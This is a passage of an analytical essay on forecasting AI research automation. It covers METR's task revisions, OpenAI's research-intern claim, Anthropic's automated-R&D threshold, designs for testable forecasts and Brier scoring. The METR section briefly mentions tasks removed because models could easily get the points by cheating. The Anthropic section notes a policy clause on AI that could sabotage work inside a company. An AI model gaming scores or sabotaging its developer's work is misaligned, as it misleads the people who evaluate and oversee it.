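Cotra expects by default that the acceleration will compound, because better models speed up researchers, who then build still better models sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive, because it assumes that every link in this feedback loop stays as strong as it is now.

Davidson considers separately what the doubling implies for each link. He now thinks that improvements in models add much more research labor than he had realized. He is only a little more confident that extra labor adds research effort, because limited computing power could still be a bottleneck, and that extra effort leads to better models. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before METR's assessment, but says that whether progress then keeps accelerating "could go either way". A skeptic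 who expects AI to automate research slowly has more reason to reconsider than one, like Naam, who doubts that automated research would set off runaway progress.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, written before METR's findings came out, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if many bottlenecks remain, making the parts that suit AI a hundred times faster would speed up progress only a little. If those parts are a fifth of the work, research overall becomes about 1.25 times as fast, and if they are half, nearly twice as fast. METR's central estimate is above 1.25, which is too high for the first case. But it doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's broader view, because they also expected rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

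They expect some familiar bottlenecks, such as compute limits and the need to collect data from real-world experiments, and others "that we haven't recognized yet because they ...".

### Whether anyone can test for unrecognized bottlenecks

There is good reason to expect such bottlenecks. When AI speeds up one part of a job, the remaining parts take up a larger share of the total time, and a step that nobody used to notice can become the slowest. By Amdahl's law, if a step takes 5% of a project's time and isn't sped up, the project can become at most 20 times faster, even if everything else takes no time.

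The forecast that "there will be bottlenecks we haven't recognized" can't be proven wrong, though, because if progress doesn't slow, a skeptic can say the bottlenecks are still to come. Kapoor and Narayanan give two past examples. The importance of high-quality practice environments for reinforcement learning wasn't clear until they turned out to be useful, and companies didn't realize how much energy infrastructure they would need until they were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers. These examples show that unexpected needs come up, but not how much they slow progress, which is what a skeptic needs to know, and Anthropic seems to have sped up despite them.

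Surprises can also make progress faster. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Davidson attributes some recent progress to AI having become easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. Someone who allows for unknown obstacles should allow for unknown shortcuts too, so uncertainty alone is a reason for a wider forecast rather than a slower one.

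People can test whether hidden bottlenecks matter without naming them. For example, a skeptic could predict that Anthropic's research pace won't reach three times its old rate by the end of 2027. If it does, hidden bottlenecks may still exist, but they weren't strong enough to justify the forecast. If the pace stays near twice the old rate, the skeptic gains some support, though compute limits could also explain this.

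The most useful next observation is therefore the pace of progress together with the amount of computing that goes into experiments. Suppose METR returns in a year:

- If the pace is well above 2 and experiment compute has grown no faster than before, Cotra's extrapolation looks better and any low ceiling looks wrong.
- If the pace has leveled off although AI is doing much more of the research, and progress picks up again wherever companies add experiment compute, the compute limits that Davidson considers plausible have arrived.
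- If extra computing doesn't help either, something else is in the way, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. The same would be true if benchmark scores kept rising quickly while agents kept failing at open-ended projects like those in the shadow evaluations.

Outsiders can't currently make this comparison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing, and gives a first set of Anthropic's figures. The share of research that AI performs isn't quite *p*, because it can grow when AI does extra work that nobody would have done before. But regular figures from several companies would let people check whether labor is growing faster than computing.

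People would also have to agree on how to measure the pace. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, defined a threefold acceleration by the growth rate of effective compute. Some participants seem to have understood it differently, even though they were given that definition. If forecasters don't settle what counts as three times the old pace before the next assessment, each of them can choose the definition that suits them.

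## Whether short-timeline forecasters move their own goalposts

Both skeptics and short-timeline forecasters can defend a failed claim by changing what they require of AI. Skeptics can raise the requirement, while forecasters can lower it, for example by calling a good coding assistant an AI researcher. Forecasters can also push the predicted date back whenever it gets close.

Changing a forecast's date is less suspicious than changing what counts as success. Suppose someone predicts in 2025 that AI will do a researcher's whole job by 2027, and a year later changes the date to 2029. Both forecasts are about the same event, so people can score both. But if the forecaster keeps 2027 and decides that "the whole job" meant only the coding, AI doing the coding by then would not show that the original forecast was right. Changing the date is ordinary updating, unless the forecaster hides the old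 date or postpones the event every year without becoming less confident.

Short-timeline forecasters should meet the same criteria for a fair revision as skeptics. They should announce the change, give a reason other than the approaching deadline, and apply the new standard to earlier results.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher that September. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 at the time, and by the end of 2025 he was saying "around 2030". The group's new forecasting model also gave later dates, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In 2026 the group moved its dates earlier, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster, and its date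 for superhuman AI researchers is now 2027.

That milestone has stayed roughly the same, since both versions require AI to do the whole job. In 2025 it meant an AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the newer model it means an AI that can fully automate AI research.

The group replaced its coding milestone with an easier one. A "superhuman coder" had to beat the best human coders on speed and be cheap enough to run in large numbers, while an "automated coder" only has to do the work of a company's coding staff. The delay at the end of 2025 was therefore larger than the change in dates. Someone who compares a 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder with a 2026 forecast for the automated coder will also overestimate how far the group has returned toward its original forecast. The group published both definitions, so readers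 can correct for this.

The model also contains a less visible bar, the time horizon AI must reach to count as an automated coder. The forecast is very sensitive to this number. If models reach that horizon and companies still need people to code, the group will have to raise it, much as Patel raised his bar for AGI. Raising it would be reasonable if the group also said its earlier number was wrong.

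So far the postponement looks like the bigger mistake. Cotra thinks METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled points to much shorter timelines than the AI 2027 team had projected, and Mowshowitz calls it several months ahead of the scenario. However, the scenario's speed-up applies only to algorithms and compares research with and without AI, whereas METR compared overall progress with an earlier period. Converting one measure to the other would probably put Anthropic further ahead, since algorithms alone would have to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and the scenario's superhuman researcher also has to handle poorly specified ones.

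### METR's changes to its tasks

Because the AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons, a change in METR's tasks can move the project's forecast dates. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

METR wanted more long tasks because the newest models could already do most of the suite. It generally removed or edited tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily get the points by cheating. It didn't remove tasks for being too easy.

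The new suite made recent progress look faster. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose 11%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell 35% and 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or from 4.6-fold growth a year to about sevenfold. METR reported this prominently and said that the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considered the new suite better overall, but acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

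METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out models that companies had withdrawn, some that would have needed a lot of extra work, and some that were too weak, given their release date, to affect the trend. METR's page of current measurements shows the old series alongside the new one, so a critic can use either. The critic's best objection is that METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of 14 before, so the top of the scale now depends more on estimates.

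The revision also implied a new prediction. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours on either suite. From that point, the old trend reaches a 40-hour horizon in April 2027 and the new one reaches it in December 2026. METR's November 2026 results already put models such as GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. Both trends were too slow, but the revised one was closer, which counts in the revision's favor by Lakatos's standard. The comparison is rough because METR had extended its tasks again by then.

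### OpenAI's research intern

In an October livestream (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this plausible but warned that "we may be totally wrong". The Information interpreted the goal as AI that can do research at the level of an intern.

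Pachocki became more specific in March 2026. The Decoder quotes him describing a system for delegated tasks "that would take a person a few days". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026, MIT Technology Review) described a system that takes on a small number of specific research problems "by itself". On a podcast, according to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its task must be. "Run this evaluation differently" would be a task for an intern, but "Go solve alignment" would not.

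On September 6, OpenAI said that it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition's references to specific tasks and a few days had been public since March, so OpenAI did not invent them to fit its results. The goal also wasn't trivial when OpenAI set it, since Pachocki said in the livestream that models could then do tasks of about five hours.

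The phrase "under human direction" is new. It could mean only that a person assigns the task, which is compatible with the system then working by itself, or it could mean that a person steps in along the way, in which case OpenAI would have lowered the bar. OpenAI's data suggest that people often step in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days.

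The definition also lacks a success rate. A system that "can" do a three-day task might succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten. OpenAI later reported a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, so its agents are probably far from reliable on longer ones. A manager would probably not be satisfied with a human intern who failed that often, but agents are fast and cheap enough that researchers can try again.

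The original goal was to accelerate researchers, and the evidence for that is indirect. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. OpenAI wrote that its findings fit a broad internal impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". That impression may be correct, but it is not a measurement of the acceleration.

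Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) fairly criticizes OpenAI for judging its own success, using its own definition and its own data. Noam Brown had told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, but he is a senior researcher at OpenAI, so his judgment isn't independent either. A better test would give agents and human interns the same projects and have outside researchers grade the results without knowing who did which.

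OpenAI's announcement presented the goal as the one from the previous autumn, without saying that the description had changed or why. It also didn't report whether the models of March 2026 would already have met the September definition. This is closer to finishing the definition of a test while marking it than to replacing a test after failing it. A skeptic who promised to be impressed by "real research taste" but defined it only after seeing the scores would deserve the same criticism.

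### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It sets capability thresholds that require stronger precautions. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research and one for AI that can dramatically accelerate progress.

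Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has a single threshold with two ways to meet it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably have to do with automating AI research.

The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Finally, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

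The comparison with the earlier pace matters in a case that the July revision was meant to settle. Suppose discoveries become so hard to make that progress without AI would fall to half its earlier pace, and AI then doubles it. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because AI that only offsets a slowdown gives little reason to expect an acceleration.

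The reason for the change is sensible, but Anthropic ruled out one way of crossing the threshold when it may have been about to cross it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. In its defense, Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version of the policy. In the changelog, it also explains the change and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

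The dispute about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold lasted through the autumn. In August the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra cited METR's assessment to argue that Anthropic already had.

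Four days later Anthropic agreed, with a qualification. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes it as basing its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. According to a document released a day earlier, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. The July wording allows for this, since it includes what Anthropic expects, but that expectation will have been wrong if the next few models don't show a doubled pace.

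Anthropic crossed the policy's "Automated R&D" threshold by meeting the condition about acceleration, not the one about replacing its researchers, so crossing it doesn't mean that Anthropic has automated AI research. A safety threshold should also trigger early, which is why a plausible link to automation is enough. A short-timeline forecaster who cites the announcement as proof of full automation would be using a much lower standard than the original forecast did.

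Removing the threshold for entry-level research is harder to defend than the July revision. Under the 2025 policy, the ability to replace a junior researcher would have been enough for an AI to cross a threshold, and by July 2026 it no longer was. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, it argued that pausing alone could leave less careful companies in the lead, and that fixed lists of safeguards had been too rigid. Those arguments support changing what happens at a threshold, but they don't obviously support removing one. Another part of the policy partly fills the gap by covering AI that could sabotage important work inside a company, and Anthropic says that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments the company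 wouldn't follow, but warns that competitors could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Which way the changes went

| Change | Announced and explained | Applied to earlier results | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's coding milestone | Yes | Readers can compare the definitions | Easier to reach |
| METR's tasks, January 2026 | Yes | To 14 of 33 models | Recent progress looks faster |
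| OpenAI's research intern | No | No | Possibly easier to reach |
| Anthropic's July wording | Yes | No earlier crossing to reconsider | Harder to reach |

A lower threshold helps a forecaster who wants to have been right, but a company that has promised precautions at a threshold benefits from raising it. Anthropic's July change therefore doesn't fit the claim that people with short timelines keep making their forecasts easier to fulfill, though it may still have served the company's interests. The November announcement is also ambiguous, because it brings extra scrutiny but may appeal to investors.

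OpenAI's next goal could produce a clearer case. In October 2025, Pachocki's target for March 2028 was a "fully automated AI researcher", along with a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. In September 2026, OpenAI described its aim as an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision", and its March 2028 target no longer included the word "fully". OpenAI may want supervision for safety, since it says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. A system that works well alone but has a supervisor as a precaution would still amount to AI research automation, while one that fails without a supervisor would not. OpenAI could still clarify which it is promising before March 2028.

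## What a testable bottleneck forecast looks like

OpenAI finished defining its research intern after it already had results to compare with the definition. Skeptics and short-timeline forecasters can both avoid this by writing out the whole forecast before they see results. A skeptic might typically start with "AI lacks research taste, and that will hold back automation for years." To make this claim testable, the skeptic has to name a capacity, a measure, a threshold and a date, predict the effect on research speed, attach a probability, and say what it would mean if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

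### From a complaint to a forecast

The forecast should name a capacity that the skeptic still thinks AI lacks. The best models choose experiments about as well as experts when someone else has set the problem, so a skeptic who doubts AI's research taste in December 2026 should name the ability to choose research questions.

Both sides then have to agree on a measure before anyone has scores on it, because who wins can depend on which measure they use. At 80% success, Naam's benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work. A forecast that AI will do eight-hour research tasks could therefore come true on the benchmarks long before it did on OpenAI's internal work.

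The threshold matters just as much. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. But Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A skeptic who predicted no usable designs would have been right, but one who predicted that no model would reach the bar would probably have been wrong.

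A threshold also needs to specify how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, but METR found that it always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks about that long, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Whether GPT-5 could "do" one of the inconsistent tasks depends on whether one success in six tries is enough.

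A forecast with a distant date should also predict intermediate steps, because otherwise nobody learns much until the deadline. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without saying exactly what would count. Redwood Research published a version precise enough to turn out true or false, gave it about a 6% chance, and wished that Anthropic had also predicted some intermediate steps.

A forecast connects the missing ability to automation by predicting how that ability would affect research speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record, gave an 8% chance that automating research would dramatically accelerate AI progress in the coming decade. That rose to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A skeptic can do the same for taste by forecasting the pace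 of research with AI that lacks it and with AI that has it, and taste is the bottleneck only if the two forecasts differ.

Someone also has to be able to check the pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's assessment, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions. The two sides could agree to accept a yes-or-no answer from an evaluator with access to the confidential evidence. They could also use an experiment like METR's pilot, which randomly assigned people to an older or a newer model and needed no company secrets.

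The probability shows how much the forecaster is risking. After METR published its November results, Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. The study he had published in August makes this believable, but only a probability written down beforehand would show how confident he had been.

Finally, the skeptic has to say what they will change if their forecast turns out to be wrong. For example, they could promise to stop citing taste as a reason to expect slow automation, which other people can hold them to. Promising only to reconsider is too weak, because anyone can reconsider and reach the same conclusion.

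### Safeguards against drift

A forecast for 2028 needs a test that will still work then. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. They recommend tests that are kept secret under strict access controls or that get new questions every month. Research questions from unpublished papers, like those in the shadow evaluations, also work, but each one is usable for only a short time. Whoever writes replacements should run a few old models on them to check that the test hasn't become easier or harder.

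Any single test can go wrong unexpectedly, so the forecast should use several different kinds, such as pairwise choices, whole projects and records of work inside a company. It should also state in advance how the results will be combined, because otherwise each side will cite the test that favored it.

Graders shouldn't know which work came from AI. The graders in the shadow evaluations did know, because Kapoor and Narayanan wanted experts who had spent months on the question rather than blind peer review, which they consider unreliable in AI. A test could use such experts and still be blind if human teams got the same question and budget, and the experts graded all the papers together with the names removed. Asking the experts to guess which papers AI wrote would show whether the blinding had worked.

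The human baseline should come from the people whose work AI is supposed to take over. The newcomers in METR's baseline are a reasonable comparison for a contractor's job, but a forecast about replacing an AI company's own researchers needs a baseline of people who already know the code.

The last safeguard is a deadline for objections. Both sides could have until three months before the first scores to argue that the test measures the wrong thing. Later objections would count only against the next test, unless they concern a fault that a neutral referee can confirm, such as leaked answers or a scoring error. If someone later changes the rules, as Epoch AI did when it banned a card in EBR-bench, the forecast should still use the original version.

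### How large the test has to be

A fair test can still be too small to settle anything. If a model picks the better item in a share *p* of *n* pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For the 92 pairs in TASTE and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. Halving that to 5 points takes about four times the data, or roughly 385 pairs (about 270 at 90% confidence). If several pairs share a proposal, they aren't fully independent, and the test needs more pairs.

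Small tests are especially a problem for the forecast that *no* system will pass, because many systems will try and one may pass by luck. Suppose the bar is 77% and a model's true rate is 72%. On 92 pairs, the model has about a 15% chance of reaching the bar. If ten such models try and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 80%. With 385 pairs, that chance falls to about 13%. A small test therefore favors the skeptic's opponent, though requiring any model that passes to repeat its result on new pairs removes most of the advantage.

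Time horizons are noisy too. In a March note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) writes that estimates from its suite of about 230 tasks are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. At the current rate of growth, that is three or four months of progress either way, so a forecast that misses by less than that may have missed by chance. Reasonable alternatives to METR's choice of curve would also lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, or raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

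### A forecast about research taste

In January 2027, a skeptic could publish the following:

- Capacity: choosing questions in AI research that turn out to be worth pursuing.
- Measures: the main test has 400 pairs of questions from research groups that have worked on both and published neither. In each pair, the group later built on one result and dropped the other. AI systems and 20 experienced researchers from other groups see only what the group knew at the start, and pick the question that paid off. There are also 20 whole projects, in which agents and human teams choose their own question within a topic and have the same six days and budget. Experts grade the papers blind.
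- Threshold: a system comes within five points of the researchers' average on the pairs, twice, and within half a point of the human teams on a six-point scale for the projects.
- Date: December 31, 2028.
- Effect on speed: a third of the work depends on human taste. So until a system passes, Anthropic's models will improve less than three times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to an evaluator with access.
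- Probability: 85% that no system passes, and 80% that the pace stays below three if none does.
- If wrong: the skeptic stops citing taste as a reason to expect slow automation.

The threshold includes margins so that a system as good as the researchers doesn't fail through bad luck. The test is void if the researchers score below 55% on the pairs, because it would have detected hardly any taste in people.

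The forecast can fail in more than one way:

| By the end of 2028 | Pace stays below three | Pace reaches three |
|---|---|---|
| No system passes | The forecast holds | AI may lack taste, but research needed it less than the skeptic thought |
| A system passes | AI has the taste, and something else is slowing research | Both parts of the forecast were wrong |

Skeptics are most likely to explain away the top right outcome, since they could still say that AI lacks taste. They would be right about that, but they would no longer have their reason for expecting slow automation.

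### A forecast about continual learning

A forecast about continual learning has to deal with a problem that Epoch AI had with EBR-bench, which is that a person can't forget a game and start again. Using two groups of people solves it:

- Capacity: getting lastingly better at a job by doing it. Notes and automatic changes to a model's weights both count, but engineers can't step in during the test.
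- Measure: three unpublished jobs that each last a month, such as looking after an unfamiliar research codebase. In the last week, everyone does the same tasks. A system's gain is its score in that week minus the score of a fresh copy that starts then. The human gain is the difference between people who have done the job all month and similar people, chosen at random, who start in the last week.
- Threshold: in at least two jobs, the system's gain is at least 80% of the human gain, and its final score at least matches that of the people who started late.
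- Date: December 31, 2028.
- Effect on speed: 40% of the work depends on learning on the job, so the pace stays below 2.5 until a system passes.
- Probability: 75% that no system passes, and 60% that the pace stays below 2.5 if none does.
- If wrong: the skeptic stops giving continual learning as a reason for long timelines, even if the weights of the winning system never changed.

The requirement for the final score keeps a system from passing just because its fresh copy was terrible. The referee should replace any job that a fresh copy already does almost perfectly, since that leaves no room to improve, and any job in which people don't improve over the month.

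A system that keeps excellent notes could prove this forecast wrong by refuting the claim about results, even if the claim about frozen weights remained true. The forecast could also fail without anyone passing the test, if the pace reaches 2.5. That may not be far off, since METR's range for Anthropic's current pace already extends to three. Skeptics who say that researchers need an ability at every step have to predict a low ceiling on the pace, because the ceiling falls as more of the work depends on that ability.

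Patel's supporters should probably give this forecast more than a 75% chance, because his range for human-level continual learning starts at the end of 2030. If they hesitate, they may not believe the longer forecast very firmly.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes the difference between the probability and the outcome and squares it. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an opponent gives only a 30% chance that no system passes the taste test:

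| Outcome | Skeptic, who said 85% | Opponent, who said 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No system passes | 0.15² ≈ 0.02 | 0.70² = 0.49 |
| A system passes | 0.85² ≈ 0.72 | 0.30² = 0.09 |

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Being wrong hurts the skeptic's score more than the opponent's, because 85% is a more confident forecast than 30%.

Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A skeptic who believes 60% but says 85% to sound firm should expect a score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.24 they should expect from saying 60%.

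One result can't show who understands AI better. If no system passes, a reader who trusted both forecasters equally should assign about a 74% probability to the skeptic being the better guide, since the skeptic gave that outcome 85% and the opponent gave it 30%. If a system passes, the reader should assign about 82% to the opponent. Several forecasts on different questions would be much stronger evidence, and Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Both forecasters need to answer the same questions, because otherwise a skeptic could earn an excellent average score by predicting every month, with 99% confidence, that nobody will automate AI research before the next.

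### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecasts of January 14, 2026 are a good model because they could be proved wrong, and she soon said that one was. At the time, the longest time horizon METR had reported was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. On March 5, she wrote that this forecast already felt "much too conservative". Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

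By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its tasks could no longer show whether her forecast was doing well. She had expected METR to write longer tasks, but hadn't said what to do if they changed the scale. METR did add longer tasks, and its November figure of around 40 hours is near the top of her January range. If that figure doesn't change much in December, her original median will have been too low by a factor of about 1.7, and her revision too high by a factor of about 2.5. These factors are approximate because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Readers can score both forecasts because she left the January one in place and published the revision separately.

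She also listed five things that AI probably would be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. If she gets four in five right, her average Brier score will be 0.16, the expected score for well-calibrated 80% forecasts. One prediction was that AI would not write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The proofs of autumn 2026 make that look wrong, though people could argue about what counts as "from scratch". She planned to have friends who understand AI well judge the tasks that were hard to test. That is fine for a personal forecast, but an opponent would want a say in choosing the judges.

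She gave a 10% chance to full automation of AI research, which she defined as a leading company being able to fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. The definition is precise, but no company will run that experiment. The short-timeline forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a similar difficulty. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AI as an automated coder when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody can observe that choice until a company faces it. Both forecasts need an observable proxy, such as the share of long projects that agents finish without help.

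### Joint work between the camps

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say in advance what each expects. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) lists examples from psychology, economics, ecology and philosophy. In one of the best known, supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, agreed on experiments where the theories predicted different results. The results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. The experiments were still worth running, because everyone could see which predictions had failed. But the camps' response shows why forecasters should also say beforehand what they will concede if they are wrong.

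In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop with people on both sides of the debate. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), concludes that new evidence may not settle the argument, because each side has assumptions that let it explain away evidence against its view. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that models have trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the software tools are at fault, and that models will catch up as soon as the tools improve. If AI automates more tasks, the skeptic can say that those were the easy ones.

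Both replies could be right, and both could be restated as forecasts. If tools are the problem, better tools should produce a sudden improvement without a new model. If AI has only taken over the easy tasks, progress should slow as AI reaches the harder ones.

Some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known essay arguing for slower change, spent the two days of that workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both groups published in Asterisk that November, lists what they agreed on. They thought AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029.

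Both groups predicted that AI would not be able to "independently discover new science" by early 2029. That is harder to defend after a year in which Claude improved a result about the zeta function that nobody had asked it to work on. They also predicted that until AI could do virtually everything people can, automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so". METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace doubled, but they never gave a number for "dramatically", so we can't tell whether a doubling contradicts the groups' prediction.

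That number would be a good place to look for the missing disagreement. Each group could say how likely it is that the pace reaches five times its old level by the end of 2028. In November 2025, the groups said they were working together on measures that would show which future is coming. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Helen Toner of CSET also took part in a workshop that informed *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways for companies, governments and outside researchers to track how much of AI research is automated. These measures will help settle the argument only when both sides give probabilities for the results.

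Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future shadow evaluations. A short-timeline forecaster in that role could approve the questions, the scaffold and the graders before the agents start. That would make it much harder to blame the setup if the agents failed again. If they succeeded, skeptics would have little reason to object to a test that two well-known skeptics had designed.

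### Bottlenecks that nobody can name yet

A skeptic may object that a forecast about taste or continual learning would miss a bottleneck that nobody has recognized yet. Toner and colleagues point out that if nobody has seen a major bottleneck, it may not exist, or it may not matter yet.

The objection is a good reason to allow for unforeseen obstacles, but a skeptic needs to state how likely they are so that others can dispute the estimate. Suppose a skeptic sees a 50% chance that AI overcomes both the taste and continual learning bottlenecks by 2030 and, if it does, a 40% chance that some unnamed obstacle still prevents full automation then. The chance of full automation by 2030 is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

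There isn't much evidence for choosing that number. Patel's old list of abilities that would be enough for AGI turned out to be incomplete, so it would be rash to put the chance of an unnamed obstacle near zero. The superforecasters gave an 82% chance of no dramatic acceleration even if AI outperformed people on month-long projects, but that figure includes obstacles people can name, such as limited computing, and it predates METR's findings at Anthropic. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, which suggests a lower chance. Something between a fifth and a half seems defensible for a date a few years off. With a much higher number, the forecast would depend mainly on the unnamed obstacle, and the only evidence for that obstacle is that surprises happen.

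The weight a skeptic gives to a hidden bottleneck should also change with the evidence. Suppose the skeptic gives a 40% chance that one is about to slow research down. If it exists, the pace has a 90% chance of staying below three through 2027; if it doesn't, that chance is 40%. The probability of a bottleneck then rises to 60% if the pace stays below three and falls to 10% if the pace reaches three. A skeptic who would keep that probability at 40% either way isn't making a forecast about research.

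Toner and colleagues also suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. A company could publish a yearly list of the research work that people still do. New entries that nobody had thought of the year before would be evidence for obstacles of this sort, even though no skeptic had named them. If the list only gets shorter, the skeptic should lower the 40%.
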